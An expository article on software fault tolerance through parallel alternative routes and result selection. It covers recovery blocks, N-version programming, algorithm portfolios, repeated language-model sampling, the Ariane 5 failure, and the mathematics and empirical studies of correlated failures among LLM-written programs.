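# Running several solution methods in parallel and selecting the best result: fault tolerance through alternative routes

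## What it means to run several solution methods for one goal

Some computer systems run several procedures for the same job at the same time and return a single result, so that they can still give a correct answer when one procedure goes wrong. The idea is older than the electronic computer. It took its modern form in the fault-tolerant software of the 1970s and reappeared in the 1990s in research on hard search problems. Developers now apply it to language models and the programming tools that use them.

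Suppose a company's invoicing program charges the wrong tax on orders from abroad, and an automated repair system receives the bug report and a test that the program fails. One method uses a language model to rewrite the faulty function. Another works without a language model, trying thousands of small mechanical edits until the failing test passes. A third searches the project's history for the last version that passed the test and restores the lines that have changed since. All three start at the same time. When they finish, the system runs the project's whole test suite on each proposed patch and submits one that passes.

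The procedures are the system's *routes*. A route can be a program, an algorithm, a model or a single attempt by a model, as long as it can reach the goal by itself. The design also needs a way to run the routes concurrently and a *selector*, which turns their results into one output. Here the selector is a test suite; other systems use a vote, a numerical score or another model acting as judge.

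The design can still fail in two ways. If the failing test encodes the wrong tax rate, all three routes will work toward the wrong result, which is a *shared failure*. Or one route may produce the right patch, but the test suite is too thin to distinguish it from a wrong one, and the system submits the wrong one. *Coverage*, the share of inputs on which at least one route is right, is the highest success rate any selector can reach by picking among the results. Adding routes can raise coverage, but it doesn't make a weak selector better at picking the right result.

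### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are synonyms in ordinary speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service, as when a customer receives an invoice with the wrong total. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, such as the wrong tax figure in memory before the invoice is printed. A *fault* is the cause of an error, such as a line of code that applies the domestic rate to a foreign address.

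The line may do no harm for years if all the orders are domestic; engineers call such a fault dormant. An error need not become a failure either, since a later step may recompute the tax and overwrite the bad figure. Fault tolerance accepts that faults are present and tries to stop them from becoming failures of the service. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a program meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

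The three terms nest. A route that returns a wrong patch has failed, but for the repair system as a whole, that failure is only a fault in one component. The system tolerates the fault if the selector returns a correct patch from another route.

### Why identical copies are not enough

Duplication is the oldest form of redundancy. Computers have long used two, three or four identical hardware channels to tolerate physical faults. This works on the assumption that components fail *independently*, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that its neighbour will fail on the same input. Duplication does not protect against design mistakes. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, points out that copying a program also copies its dormant faults, so each program in a redundant set must be developed separately.

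Avižienis and colleagues hold that, for solid faults, which the same input triggers every time, the channels must carry out the same function through separate designs. They make an exception for elusive software faults, whose triggering conditions are hard to reproduce (an unlucky coincidence of timing, for instance). For these, it can be enough to return to a saved state and run the identical program again.

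On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems to measure its attitude and movement. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it in "hot" standby. If the on-board computer detected that the active unit had failed, it was to switch to the other. This is a minimal but complete case of the design, with two routes running at once and a simple selector.

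Some 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in each unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number depended on horizontal velocity and was too large. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had much lower horizontal velocities early in its flight, and had left this conversion unprotected against overflow. The specification required a unit to report any such exception and shut down its processor. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason one data cycle later (at most 72 milliseconds), so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer then interpreted a diagnostic bit pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, and the launcher broke up. The calculation that caused the failure had no use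 after lift-off and was still running only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns.

In engineering terms, the unprotected conversion was the fault, which lay dormant throughout Ariane 4's service. The out-of-range value was the error, and the loss of attitude data was the failure. Both units' hardware was working when they shut themselves down. The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures, for which a backup of the same design is a rational remedy.

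A second unit with separately written software might have saved the flight. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow and protected four, but their reasoning for leaving the other three unprotected turned out to be wrong for one of them. Another team might well have protected all seven. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which required a shutdown on any exception and, by joint agreement of the project partners, left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) quoted the Board's conclusion that the cause lay in "specification and design errors". Separate programming is a remedy for design errors, but it does much less about errors in a specification that every team shares.

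### Four origins

Avizienis found the first published suggestion of the idea in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834. In an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, Dionysius Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate "computers" (people who calculate) and thought the check "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". The modern work has four main sources, which developed largely independently and differ in how they run the methods and select a result.

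The earliest of these methods is the *recovery block*, which Brian Randell introduced in a 1975 paper. He had begun a long investigation of system reliability at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970, and *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) recounts the technique's history. According to the abstract of the paper's reprint, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), the technique targets "residual design inadequacies" as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. A recovery block holds a main procedure and one or more alternates. The system runs the main procedure and applies an acceptance test, a check that a result must pass before anything else may use it. If the result fails, the system restores its earlier state and runs the next alternate. The original scheme therefore tries its routes in turn and uses no computation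 on the alternates until it needs them.

*N-version programming* began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described it in papers published in 1977 and 1978, the second titled *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification without contact. All the versions then run, and a general-purpose decision procedure looks for a result on which they agree. The same voting procedure can serve many applications with little change, whereas engineers have to design a new acceptance test for each one. With only two versions, though, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it. The method rested on the conjecture that working separately would make identical faults much rarer, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a well-known experiment in 1986.

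Avizienis identifies a weakness in each technique. A recovery block passes along any error that its acceptance test does not detect, and N-version software fails when a majority of versions hold the same erroneous state. Both techniques have been used outside the laboratory. By 1990 engineers had built systems that tolerate software faults for railway switching, flight control and nuclear reactor monitoring, and the flight control computers of the Boeing 737-300 used diverse hardware and software.

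*Algorithm portfolios* address a different problem, mainly slowness. In combinatorial search, where a program looks for a solution among an enormous number of combinations, one correct algorithm may solve a problem in a second while another runs for days. Experiments in 1995 compared several such algorithms and found none that was best on every problem. Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg responded in 1997 with a formal framework. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) explains that this framework spreads computing time over several algorithms, somewhat as an investor spreads money. They tested it on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Since the main aim is to save time, the selector can simply take the answer of whichever algorithm finishes first.

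The newest source of alternatives is repeated attempts by one language model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues with tests that check a proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, its coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, rose to 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage turns into performance where an automatic check can find the successful attempt, as in coding and formal proofs. Elsewhere, the right answer may go unrecognised among the other attempts.

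### How one model supplies several routes

Unlike a conventional program, which normally returns the same output for the same input, a language model usually returns different outputs because it chooses its text partly at random. It produces text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a score for each token that could come next, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

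A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take a model that has begun to write a function and has only two candidates for the next token: "for", which opens a loop, with a score of 3, and "return", which leads to a one-line solution, with a score of 2. At temperature 1 the model opens a loop 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the favourite wins practically every time. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one different draw near the beginning can send two attempts towards quite different programs.

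Several samples from one model therefore fall between identical copies and separate designs. An unlucky draw resembles an elusive fault, which another attempt will often avoid. If the model never learned the relevant tax rule, or learned it wrongly, the mistake is closer to a solid fault, and drawing more samples is unlikely to help much because the same trained model produces them all.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a *coding agent* as a model combined with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools. Agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor can read files, run a program, look at the error message and correct their own work over many steps. This makes N-version programming cheaper, because it used to require several teams of programmers. Ron and colleagues paired 23 models with their harnesses and asked each pair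 to write the same program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in total. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening on 200 test cases.

Agents can enter the design at two points. Ron and colleagues used them to write programs that could then run together, with a vote selecting the result. The finished programs are the routes, and a mistake in one of them can recur on every input that triggers it for as long as the program is in service. In the repair system described at the start, an agent's attempt would be the route, and it would end once the system had accepted or rejected the patch.

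### Two designs that look similar

A system may also run several processes at once because it has divided a task into parts. One agent writes the database code, another the user interface and a third the documentation, and the system joins the pieces. Every part is necessary, so if each of the three succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole succeeds only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and each additional part lowers the figure. With alternative routes, one success can be enough, provided that the selector finds it. Both arrangements can look the same in a diagram of parallel boxes, but if one box is removed, a system of alternatives can still return a complete answer, while the result of a divided task is missing a part. Many real systems combine the two, for instance by dividing a task and then running alternative routes for the part most likely to fail.

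The other related design has several methods but uses only one on any given problem. The system examines the problem first and predicts which method will suit it. Much of the research on algorithm selection concerns this prediction, and the set of available methods is also called a portfolio, which can cause confusion. The advantage is that the system runs one method instead of several. But it chooses before there is any result to inspect, so if the prediction is wrong, there is no other result to select. If the chosen method fails, the system fails too unless something detects the failure and starts another method.

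## How much redundancy can gain, and how shared failure limits it

Running three routes instead of one roughly triples the computation, so a builder needs to estimate the gain in advance. The simplest estimate uses the number of routes, N, and the probability p that each one is right, and assumes that the routes fail independently. This estimate is easy to calculate but usually too optimistic. The size of the error depends on how much the inputs vary in difficulty, which N and p don't measure.

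### If routes failed independently

With a perfect selector, the system succeeds whenever at least one route is right. Each route is wrong with probability 1 − p, so N independent routes are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.8, three routes all fail on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of inputs, so coverage is 0.992. Most of the gain comes from the second route, which raises coverage from 0.8 to 0.96, while the third adds only 0.032.

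A majority vote needs more than one right route. Suppose that N is odd and that a result is simply right or wrong, so that all wrong results count as the same answer. A particular set of k routes will be right, and the others wrong, with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) such sets, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. The vote succeeds when k is more than half of N:

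P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > N/2.

With three routes, the vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, which is better than a single route but 0.096 below the perfect selector. That gap equals the probability that only one route is right and the other two outvote it.

Voting lowers the success rate when each route usually fails. At p = 0.4, the formula gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than the 0.4 that one route achieves alone. A perfect selector would get 0.784 from the same three routes, nearly double the single-route rate.

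Suppose N independent routes each give the correct answer with probability p, and a majority vote selects the result. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding routes makes the vote more reliable if p is above ½. In that case, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the vote fails is at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as routes are added. With p = 0.8 and 25 routes, this bound is about 1%. If p is below ½, adding routes drives the vote towards certain failure.

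### Why separate development is not enough

If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reject this calculation even for programs whose developers never communicated. Their reason comes from a probability model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out for NASA.

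The model randomly draws a program from the population of all programs that developers might write to a given specification, and an input according to how often each input occurs in use. The function θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on input x, so it is high for inputs that most developers would get wrong.

Take one input and draw two programs separately. Both fail on it with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for any known input the failures are independent. But a designer does not know which input will come next, and has to average θ² over all of them. Writing E for the average over inputs and Var for the variance, the definition of variance gives

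P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The independence assumption predicts E[θ]². The variance is never negative, so this prediction is too low unless θ is the same on practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Two coins can land tails together more often than independence predicts, even if neither affects the other. In one example, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

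Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. His example is an aircraft's flight-control software, for which a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in calm air. The probability that the second program fails, given that the first has failed, is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

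If every program fails on the same 10% of inputs and no others, a pair also fails on 10%, so adding a second program doesn't help. If instead every input has a 10% chance of making a randomly chosen program fail, two programs chosen independently both fail only 1% of the time. A single program fails 10% of the time in either case, so a builder cannot tell which case applies by measuring one program's failure rate.

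A low failure rate does not bring the routes closer to independence either. Littlewood and colleagues construct a small example in which every program succeeds on 99% of demands, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the remaining demands. A randomly drawn program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability of about 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

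The same reasoning applies to votes, so the binomial sum must be calculated for each level of difficulty and the results then averaged. Eckhardt and Lee did this for a distribution they considered plausible, since they had no data from which to estimate one. In that distribution, about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, no input caused more than 10% of the population of programs to fail, and the average program failed with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Voting among five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

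That is still a large gain, and under the model, voting is guaranteed to help on average if no input makes more than half the population fail. On inputs that do, voting raises the failure rate. If θ is 0.6 on some input, a single program fails there 60% of the time, a vote of three 65% and a vote of five 68%. When a population has inputs of both kinds, extra versions may help at first and then hurt. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is lowest at seven versions and rises after that. In another, it ends up higher than a single program's.

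### Routes built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each version to come from a different development method, for instance with its own programming language or its own way of testing. Methods A and B then have separate difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, and

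P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the pair does better than two independent methods would.

Suppose programs written by method A fail with probability 0.3 on half of all inputs and 0.1 on the other half, and method B has the opposite pattern. A program of either kind fails with probability 0.2 overall, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.04. Two A programs fail together with probability 0.05, the average of 0.09 and 0.01. One A and one B program fail together with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 on every input.

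A builder cannot count on a negative covariance, because Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. It is more useful to know that, other things being equal, a pair of programs from two methods with different difficulty functions does better than a pair from one method, even if the covariance is positive. But if method B differs from method A mainly by being much less reliable, a pair of A programs can be the better choice.

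This advice also depends on the selector. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread methods over certain systems in which one right version is enough, but no simple rule for a vote of two out of three. In a constructed example, three classes of input each make up 10% of the total. Method A always fails on classes 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3, while all three are right on everything else. Each method is right on 80% of inputs, and so is a vote among three routes built with A. If the routes are built with A, B and C instead, two of them fail on each of the three classes, and the vote is right on only 70% of inputs. But every input now has at least one route that gets it right, so spreading out the failures has raised coverage from 80% to 100%, which helps a selector that can recognise a right answer.

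### A mixture of easy and hard inputs

A gap between coverage and voting can appear even when every attempt uses the same method. Suppose a language model answers each question several times, in separate attempts, and each answer is either right or wrong. An attempt is right with probability 0.95 on 70% of the questions and 0.2 on the other 30%. One attempt scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725 on average.

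With three attempts, the vote's success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.993 on the easy questions and falls from 0.2 to 0.104 on the hard ones. Weighted by each group's share of the questions, the gain of about 3.0 percentage points and the loss of about 2.9 almost cancel, and the vote scores 0.726. With five attempts, the success rate on the easy questions can rise only slightly further, while the rate on the hard ones keeps falling.

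| Attempts | Vote | Vote if failures were independent | Coverage | Coverage if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.726 | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.868 | 0.902 | 0.998 |
| Very many | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A vote of five attempts scores slightly less than a single attempt, which averages 0.725. If attempts failed independently, the vote would score 0.868. The probability θ that an attempt fails is 0.05 on easy questions and 0.8 on hard ones, so E[θ] is 0.275 and Var(θ) is 0.118. Two attempts both fail on 19.4% of questions, compared with 7.6% under independence, and once one attempt has failed, the next fails with probability 0.70.

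The table also shows the design's two limits separately. With five attempts, about 10% of questions get no right answer. For another 18.5%, at least one attempt is right, but the vote selects a wrong answer.

### Where a plurality vote ends up

In the mixture, the vote's score approaches 0.70 as samples are added, because the right answer is the more likely one on 70% of questions. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove the general version, which allows any number of different wrong answers per question. If a system takes separate samples from one model and returns the most common answer, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's single most common answer is right.

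The proof compares the right answer with one competitor at a time. Suppose each attempt gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.25, with the rest scattered among others. Each attempt then adds 0.15 to the right answer's expected lead. Chance can reverse the lead in a small sample, but the probability that this competitor ties or leads after N attempts is at most exp(−N × 0.15²/2), or about 1% after 400 attempts. The right answer therefore wins in the long run even though most attempts are wrong. If the probabilities are 0.30 for the right answer and 0.45 for the wrong one, the same argument shows that the wrong answer wins in the long run, even though coverage, the probability that at least one attempt is right, is 97% after ten attempts.

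The distribution of wrong answers can therefore matter more than their number. In the mixture, each hard question has only one possible wrong answer, which 80% of attempts give. If those attempts were instead split evenly among eight wrong answers, each would get 10% and the right answer would lead with 20%. With enough attempts, the vote would then be right on every question, although average accuracy would still be 0.725.

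The theorem assumes that the attempts are separate draws, so it does not cover agents that read and revise one another's answers. It also does not guarantee full coverage with many attempts, because coverage approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly.

The quantities in these models were nearly impossible to estimate for programs written by people, because finding θ for one input would require many separately written programs. A language model can easily produce many attempts at one question, and Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated answer probabilities from up to 90 samples per question. A builder can do the same on a representative set of questions to predict how a vote will behave before deploying it.

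### Measuring shared failure

A builder who already has a set of routes can run them on the same tests and record which tests each route fails. Two finished programs may fail on entirely different inputs or on the same ones, regardless of the average over all possible programs.

**Expected overlap** is the number of failures that two routes would share by chance. If route i fails Fᵢ of T tests and route j fails Fⱼ, it is

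Eᵢⱼ = Fᵢ Fⱼ / T.

When one route fails 20 of 200 tests and another fails 30, they would both fail 3 of the same tests on average if their failures were independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) subtract the expected overlap from the observed overlap and divide by the standard deviation expected by chance. Here the standard deviation is about 1.5, so an observed overlap of 12 is 5.9 standard deviations above the expected value.

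The calculation treats all tests as equally likely to cause a failure. If some tests are harder than others, routes built in complete isolation will share more failures than the calculation predicts, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. A large overlap therefore does not show that one route copied another, or even that the two contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by separately analysing ordinary tests and edge cases (inputs at the limits of what a program must handle).

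**Phi (φ)** is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two records of passes and failures. If O is the observed number of shared failures,

φ = (T × O − Fᵢ Fⱼ) / √(Fᵢ Fⱼ (T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ)).

In the example, φ is 0.42. Zero means the overlap is exactly what chance predicts, and a negative value means the routes tend to fail on different tests. Unlike the number of standard deviations, φ does not grow just because there are more tests. With 2,000 tests and the same proportions, φ would still be 0.42, while the distance from chance would rise from 5.9 standard deviations to nearly 19.

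Two routes can have a low φ and still often fail together. If each fails 100 of 200 tests and they share 50 of those failures, φ is zero, yet a quarter of the tests are left without a right answer. Also, φ can be below 1 even when the failures overlap as much as possible. If all 20 failures of the better route in the example were also failures of the other, φ would be only 0.79, because the routes fail different numbers of tests. And since φ depends only on which tests each route fails, it cannot distinguish two routes that return the same wrong answer from two that return different ones, which a vote can often tell apart.

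**The effective number of routes** converts a correlation into a count. Suppose that N routes each estimate a quantity, with errors of equal variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair. Averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. If ρ is positive, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many routes the system runs. For repeated attempts by one model at questions with right or wrong answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič give ρ as Var(p)/(m(1 − m)), where p is the success probability on each question and m is its average. They point out that this ρ reflects how much the difficulty of the questions varies, since the attempts do not influence one another.

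In the mixture, ρ is 0.59. Three attempts are therefore equivalent to 1.37 independent ones, five are equivalent to 1.48, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 1.69. These figures describe the variance of an average and do not predict the accuracy of a vote. When the number of attempts increases from three to five, the effective number rises and coverage improves by more than five points, but the vote becomes less accurate.

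Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture shared failure, and a second mixture supports their doubt. In this mixture, the model is always right on 52% of questions, always wrong on 14%, and right with probability 0.6 on the remaining 34%. Average accuracy and ρ are almost the same as before, at 0.72 and 0.59, but the accuracy of a large vote now approaches 0.86 instead of 0.70, because the majority becomes right on every question in the 0.6 group. ρ does limit how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that when answers are only right or wrong, even an unlimited number of votes cannot move accuracy by more than 2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) in either direction, which is about 16 points for both mixtures.

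**Redundancy effectiveness** compares the gain from a vote with the gain that independence would have allowed. Nogueira and colleagues define it as

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single),

where R_single is the average reliability of the individual routes, R_vote is the measured reliability of the vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the same routes failed independently. If these are 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90, the vote has delivered 0.04 of a possible 0.10, and effectiveness is 0.4. The vote of five in the first mixture has an effectiveness of −0.06, since it does worse than a single attempt.

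Nogueira and colleagues count a program as reliable only if it passes every test for its problem. To find R_independent, they calculate the probability that a majority passes one test and raise it to the power T, the number of tests. This makes the ratio erratic for any one group of programs. Suppose that three programs each fail 2 of 20 tests. None is fully correct, so R_single is 0. The probability that a majority passes one test is 0.972, so R_independent is 0.972²⁰, or 0.57. If no two programs fail the same test, the vote passes every test and the ratio is 1/0.57, or about 1.8. If two programs share even one failure, the ratio is 0. The ratio is also meaningless when independence would allow almost no gain. Nogueira and colleagues therefore total the actual gains and the possible gains over many groups before dividing.

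High effectiveness does not show that the vote was worth having, because it is measured against the average route, not the best one. If three routes are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 79% of the time, well above the average of 70%. The vote's effectiveness is a perfect 1, but the system would do better to run only the best route, which is right 90% of the time.

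## Building routes that fail on different inputs

A builder can control how much two routes' failures overlap only indirectly, by choosing what the routes share, such as a specification, an algorithm, a programming language, a compiler, the model that wrote them, the prompt it received or the form of the input. Varying one of these helps only if sharing it was making the routes fail together, which is hard to judge in advance. Some of the easiest things to vary make little difference.

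### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the specification of the Launch Interceptor Program, a function that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The function checks 15 conditions about points on a plane, such as whether three of them fit inside a circle of a given size, and combines the results into a decision. The students each wrote a version in Pascal without communicating with one another.

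As Ron and colleagues describe the procedure, each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. From each version's failure rate, they calculated on how many inputs two or more versions would fail if failures were independent. The actual number was so much higher that they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They later found that a few kinds of fault, mostly in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the coincident failures.

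Supporters of N-version programming objected that the result reflected the way the students had worked. They argued that a professional project would have better training and stricter rules for developing the versions, so fewer teams would make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that N-version programming was useless. Some later evidence supports the objection. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner development protocols greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

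A better process may remove many shared mistakes, but in Eckhardt and Lee's model the remaining failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, screening, million random inputs and definition of failure, and did not suggest an algorithm to the agents. Of the 69 configurations of agent, model and language, 48 passed the screening. Of the other 21, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 crashed immediately, and 4 ran but gave a wrong answer.

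On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. This comparison understates how much the versions had in common, because the worst version failed so often that it accounts for most of the shared failures expected by chance. Without it, the expected number would drop to about 31, while the observed number would hardly change.

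Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions calculated the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle, but for three points almost in a line the circumcircle is much larger. For example, a circle of radius 1 encloses the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A faulty version would report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

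This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Changing the language or the agent therefore did little to make versions fail on different inputs. Where both versions in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents. Codex was the only one of the five agent systems whose admitted versions never failed, but that result comes from 11 programs, each from a single run.

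The specification also caused disagreement because it left unclear whether two of the conditions referred to the interior angle between three points or to the angle that completes the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the program compares decimal numbers with a small tolerance, so the two angles can give different results near a threshold. A version that used a different angle from the reference program counted as wrong.

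Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. They counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed on it. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups. But the worst group failed 419 times.

The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those 18 would then fail on all 419. There are 5,406 such groups, which is close to the 5,452 groups in which Ron and colleagues found any failures. If this reconstruction is right, the shared mistake caused about 157 of the average version's failures and about 131 of the average group's, so voting removed only a sixth of them. Voting removed almost all of the other failures, which averaged 230 per version,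 but about 95% of those came from the worst version.

A builder with the reference program and the million tests could test all 27 versions and deploy one that never failed. Voting is more useful without such a reference, when nobody can tell which versions are sound.

In safety-critical work, even a perfect record on these tests would call for caution. A million random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, while the target in Eckhardt and Lee's example was less than one failure in a billion. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in service. Testing against the reference program cannot reveal errors in the specification itself, because the reference program and the versions follow the same specification.

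### What a change of model, language or prompt is worth

The Launch Interceptor Program is a single task, and its results depend heavily on one geometric mistake. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed a screening on three basic tests.

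On average, a single remaining program was fully correct with probability 0.88. A majority vote raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Redundancy effectiveness, the part of the gain possible under independence that the vote delivered, was 0.43 with three and 0.44 with five. It was lower when all the programs in a group had something in common:

| What the programs in a group shared | Effectiveness, 3 programs | Effectiveness, 5 programs |
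|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Groups that mixed at least two models had an effectiveness of 0.44 at both sizes, as did groups that mixed languages or prompts. The choice of model therefore makes the largest difference, and prompt style makes almost none. In groups of three, each of the twelve models was more effective when combined with other models than with more of its own programs.

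The combination of models matters too. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of five programs from these two reached an effectiveness of 0.69. Groups of five from two weaker models, Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did worse than their average member. But high effectiveness did not make a combination the best choice. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, just below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

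Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases. The average overlap between two programs was 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that difference arises because each problem had about 21 edge cases but only ten ordinary tests. The larger number of tests alone would raise the figure from 2.0 to about 3.0 if the correlation stayed the same. The evidence that failures overlap more on edge cases is therefore weaker than the two averages suggest, although it is in the direction Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict if edge cases vary more in difficulty.

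Differences in code are an unreliable guide to how differently programs fail. Programs from different models looked less alike than programs from the same model, but much of the difference was superficial. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs and often found one mistake behind several patterns of failure. In one problem, the answer depended on how values were arranged in a grid, and 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure. Most of these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the arrangement.

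Voting among such programs can still help, because it works when programs fail on different inputs, whatever the cause. But the benefit is fragile, because a new input may trigger the shared mistake in all of them. In another problem, many programs used a slow algorithm and failed on the same large inputs, so voting among them would not have helped.

The twelve models did not include the largest systems available, and the tasks were self-contained contest problems. Nogueira and colleagues consider such problems a best case for independence because each has a precise specification and a single correct behaviour. Larger projects add ambiguous requirements, which are another cause of routes failing together.

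### Why pairs of programs can look much better

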